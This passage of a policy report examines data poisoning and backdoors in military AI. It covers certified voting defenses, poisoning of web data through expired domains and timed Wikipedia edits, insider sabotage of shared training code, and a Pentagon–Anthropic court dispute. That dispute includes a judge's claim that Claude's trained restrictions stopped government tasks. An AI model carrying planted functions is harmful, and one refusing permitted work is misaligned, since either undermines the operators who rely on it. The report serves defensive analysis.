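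A developer could instead group the data by curator. If each of 25 curators supplied the data for one model, a dishonest curator would control one vote, however many pictures they poisoned. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of data and shows that the guarantee depends on how many groups one poisoned item can affect. By the same reasoning, if each curator's data went into three groups, the vote of 17 to 6 would withstand one dishonest curator but not necessarily two.

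Grouping by curator requires trustworthy records of who supplied what. It may also make the models worse, since one curator may have only daytime pictures and another only pictures of deserts.

The vote gives no protection against someone who writes training code that all the models share. That person could add a few lines that plant the same behavior in all 25, and the vote would be unanimous. An insider could carry out a similar attack through a shared pretrained model, a shared labeling guide or the program that counts the votes. Separate teams could write separate training programs, but this would be expensive, and the teams might still overlook the same problems.

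#### The cost in accuracy

More models can mean more protection, but each then learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi reported these results:

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy | Added or removed examples tolerated, for half of test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
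| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

Altering an example counts as two changes: removing the old version and adding a new one. With 1,000 models, each one learned from about 50 pictures of animals and vehicles and was right only 23% of the time on its own. A weapon program could hardly accept that accuracy, since ordinary mistakes would probably do more harm than a rare saboteur.

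This defense loses much less accuracy if only the labels are suspect, as when a contractor labels pictures that the military took itself. All the models can then learn general features from all the pictures without using the labels. With 1,000 models, this version correctly classified 89.02% of pictures of animals and vehicles, and half of its answers could withstand 392 wrong labels.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) strengthened the guarantees in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by dividing the data into smaller pieces and using each piece to train several models. This raised the share of test images with a correct, guaranteed answer by up to 4.77 percentage points without reducing accuracy, but it required several times as many models.

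Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many wrong labels each model could withstand, instead of pessimistically assuming that one was enough to corrupt it. In one test, 10 models tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels under this calculation than 1,000 models did under the old one. The method covers only wrong labels, and works best for an idealized network with infinitely wide layers.

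Other defenses may not improve much on this kind of voting. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, such voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the separate models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

A language model's answers are also harder to count, because 25 models could recommend the same action in 25 different wordings, or write 25 different programs that all work. NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that poisoning affects only some of them, but it gives no numerical guarantee.

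### Web data and outside labelers

All these controls are easier to apply to a small, closed collection than to the data behind a large language model. The Minuteman III software was small, and engineers at a few known companies wrote it. Donaghy and colleagues drew on 332 million documents for a model that is tiny by current standards, and about 80% of the text came from the web. One person reading a document a minute during working hours would need more than 2,700 years to read them all.

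Much of this text has no accountable author. Many data sets are lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses have expired. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and replace the content. NSA says an attacker can spend as little as $60 to control enough of one large data set to poison it effectively. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before it makes one of its regular copies for download, so that volunteers don't have time to undo the change first. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

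Developers can use hashes to discard anything at the expired addresses that has changed since the curator listed it, but pages collected straight from the web have no approved original to compare against. NSA calls filtering out malicious data at this scale "a best-effort endeavor." It suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and advises organizations that can't check web data properly not to use it.

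Donaghy and colleagues took their documents from four public collections and relied mainly on the collections' creators to filter them. Anyone can confirm which documents went into the model, but a poisoned document that the creators missed would be in every repeat of the training run, however exact.

Outside labelers can be hard to identify. A developer can give each one a key and record every label, but a contractor may hire and replace the labelers quickly. The developer might know only an account name, and one person could have several accounts. Grouping the data by labeler would then give that person several votes.

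A military program could avoid much of this by training a small classifier from scratch on pictures it took and labeled itself. Two people could realistically check each of 20,000 pictures. But many developers start from a large pretrained model because it needs fewer new examples, and the result then depends on a huge, open data set as well as the small, closed one. NSA advises buyers to ask the maker of such a model to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. An honest maker could sign that even if an insider had poisoned the data without being detected.

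## 2024 to 2026: who may build and change military models

The National Security Agency's guidance on training data is only advice. Congress began to turn similar concerns into law in December 2025, when it passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law. The act requires the Pentagon to write security rules for military AI but lets it decide most of their content.

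### The rules for developers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) deals most directly with sabotage. It requires a security framework to address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. The framework applies to source code, training data, training methods, weights and evaluation software, so it covers nearly everything an insider could change.

However, the clause on insider threats mentions only the Department of Defense's own workforce. Private companies train most large models, and the framework binds them only once the Pentagon writes it into its procurement rules. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the Pentagon must also add the framework to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for assessing contractors that handle certain sensitive data. An assessor checking a company's data protection is not looking for a planted function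 in its model.

Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework itself. It also gives priority to the most capable AI systems. A small program that recognizes vehicles is not among them, although sabotaging it could do more harm than sabotaging a large office assistant. The law partly addresses this by requiring protection in proportion to the risk from theft or tampering.

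Two other sections have firmer dates. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon until mid-June 2026 to adopt a department-wide AI security policy, and until August 31 to report to Congress on gaps in its protection. Section 1533 calls for a team by June 2026 to oversee AI models and a framework by June 2027 for assessing them, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

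Section 1638 of the previous year's act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on January 9, 2026. It requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That clause limits which uses suppliers can forbid but does not concern how they build their models.

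| Rule | Status | Independent examiner | Staff screening | Control of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Law; policy due June 2026 | Standards for testing and auditing, but no independent body | Security training only | Only through general protection against tampering and supply chain attacks |
| Section 1513 | Law; binds contractors only through procurement rules | Not required | Framework must address insider threats | Framework must address data poisoning |
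| Section 1533 | Law; framework due June 2027 | Left to the framework | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
| Section 1638 | Law; a statement of policy | No | No | No |
| "Any lawful use" clause | In force since January 2026 | No | No | No |

None of these provisions itself requires an independent team to search a model for a function that its developer planted.

The act for fiscal 2027 may add more. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, June 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision appears to concern the decision to use force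 rather than the people who train the model. Congress was still debating the bill in early December (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

### Clearing a company and screening its staff

Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. Employees who handle classified information also need individual clearances, but an engineer can prepare data for a commercial model without seeing any. If the company later adapts that model for the military, anything the engineer planted may remain in it.

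Sections 1512 and 1513 do not require anything like the Personnel Reliability Program. The Pentagon could add such a requirement to its framework, but it would have to decide how far back in a model's history to apply it, since thousands of people may have contributed to the data.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By March 2026, the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, which it had previously cleared. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

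Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

#### What the government said a supplier could do

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He added that new data from the company could make the model worse over time, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

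Michael did not accuse Anthropic of planting anything. He based his suspicion on its contract demands, its statements to the press and a question one of its executives asked about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the question to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

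Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, made the argument without relying on Anthropic's motives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected that commanders cannot plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

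#### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch." Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask. The model does not change on its own. Anthropic also cannot update Claude like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it.

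Anthropic said its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government did not rebut the evidence about access. On March 17, Michael had said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later said the threat was "model poisoning," in which the company would deliver a sabotaged replacement.

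That later argument is much stronger technically. The Pentagon's testers give a model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. These tests should detect a general decline in a model's performance, but they could easily miss a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted. But the same danger exists with any supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument against Anthropic in particular was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models."

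The Pentagon also did not separate the risk assessment from the contract talks, whereas the Air Force's nuclear program separates buying from certification. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization and had the necessary expertise.

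#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The quoted phrase about unwanted function is close to a definition of a planted function. A broader 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

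Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the government had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, which said "I think we are very close here."

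On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." In his view, the dispute over the military operation left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work when needed. The majority did not require a bad motive. It also gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of access, because the Pentagon can't keep using systems that are never updated, and Anthropic shapes every new version.

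Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The judges disagreed partly about what kind of behavior matters. A restriction that a supplier openly discloses is not a planted function, because the customer can read about it and buy something else. But if a model refuses an order, the operator has the same problem whether or not the supplier disclosed the restriction. There is little evidence on how often models would refuse. Lin's order describes one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users.

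Neither ruling was about an employee who plants a function without the company's leaders knowing. A contract that permits every lawful use would not protect against such an employee.

The appeals court's ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in place, even though Lin set aside the other designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

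### Frequent new models and slow certification

The appeals court's remark about amber reflects a real military need. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's AI systems as essential to the faster pace of operations and reports that the Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade them. Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. An old model may fail to recognize an enemy's new equipment, which could lead to deaths.

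The Air Force does not allow developers to deliver nuclear-critical software continuously, and it accepts slower releases as a result. Its rules would be especially awkward to apply to a new language model. A small change to certified code may need only a selective retest, but a newly trained model may have no unchanged part, so each version would probably need a complete examination.

People outside Anthropic tested each Claude model before approving it for the Pentagon, so the process was not continuous delivery in the strict sense. The larger difference from nuclear practice is that nuclear programs search their software for sabotage, which faster testing would not replace. The Pentagon may reasonably accept the risk of sabotage in return for speed when a model drafts reports, but this would be hard to defend for anything that could arm a weapon.

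### Learned components near nuclear command

US officials have said more in public about general limits on military AI than about particular systems. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decisions about nuclear forces but must never make them. That November, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement covers how a government would check a model that advises the people who decide.

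After Trump's order, NNSA, which supplies the warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Lin's order does not describe that work, so it is not evidence that Claude was part of a weapon or its controls.

There are three main positions on whether *learned components*, parts that get their behavior from training, belong near nuclear command.

#### Keep them out

Nancy Leveson, who led the review of the Space Shuttle's outside software checks, makes the engineering case for excluding AI. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) attributes the good safety record of nuclear weapons to conservative design. Engineers relied on simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation and kept software out of the most critical functions. She accepts that software will be unavoidable in future, but she would prohibit AI because nobody can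 establish adequate trust in it.

Her argument applies even when every component works as designed. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software switched to a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software could do this. A learned component could have many behaviors that nobody specified, and examiners would have no design document listing them.

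Leveson's objection concerns assurance, so it still applies even though AI has become far more capable since she wrote. Examiners still cannot show that a large model lacks a planted function. If AI is excluded, however, commanders might have to do without a tool that detects something people and older software miss.

#### Allow them behind a barrier

A less restrictive policy would allow learned components only where they cannot affect a Critical Signal. It would extend the isolation design that the Air Force already offers for frequently updated software. Verifiers would examine the barrier, which consists of ordinary hardware and code, instead of having to explain billions of weights. They would confirm that even a completely sabotaged model could not create or block a Critical Signal. Leveson's work partly supports this approach. She wants systems in which an intruder who gets in still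 can't do harm, and she considers physical isolation one of the few security methods that have worked well.

However, people can carry a model's influence across the barrier. Leveson describes how Stuxnet, a malicious program, made the controllers of Iranian centrifuges register too low a speed. The controllers responded correctly to the false reading by speeding the machines up until they wore out. A sabotaged model that summarized warning data could mislead honest officers in the same way, and they would then send a genuine signal. The barrier would therefore also have to protect the information officers use to decide, for example by requiring confirmation from a source that does not use the model.

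#### Build a route to certification

Supporters of certification could argue that a ban will not keep learned components out for long, because they may arrive inside products that the rules treat as less critical, such as mission planning software. With certification, examiners would at least review these components, and developers would have a reason to keep good records. The best candidate for certification would be a small image classifier with a closed set of training pictures, because a second team could check the pictures and repeat the training. The assessment framework due in June 2027 might be a starting point, although Congress did not write it for nuclear weapons.

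The main obstacle is the requirement that nuclear-critical software do what it should "and nothing else." An examiner can't honestly certify that a large neural network meets this requirement, and a weaker certificate might lead commanders to trust the model too much. Before certifying even a small classifier, the Air Force would need to measure how often its examiners find planted backdoors.
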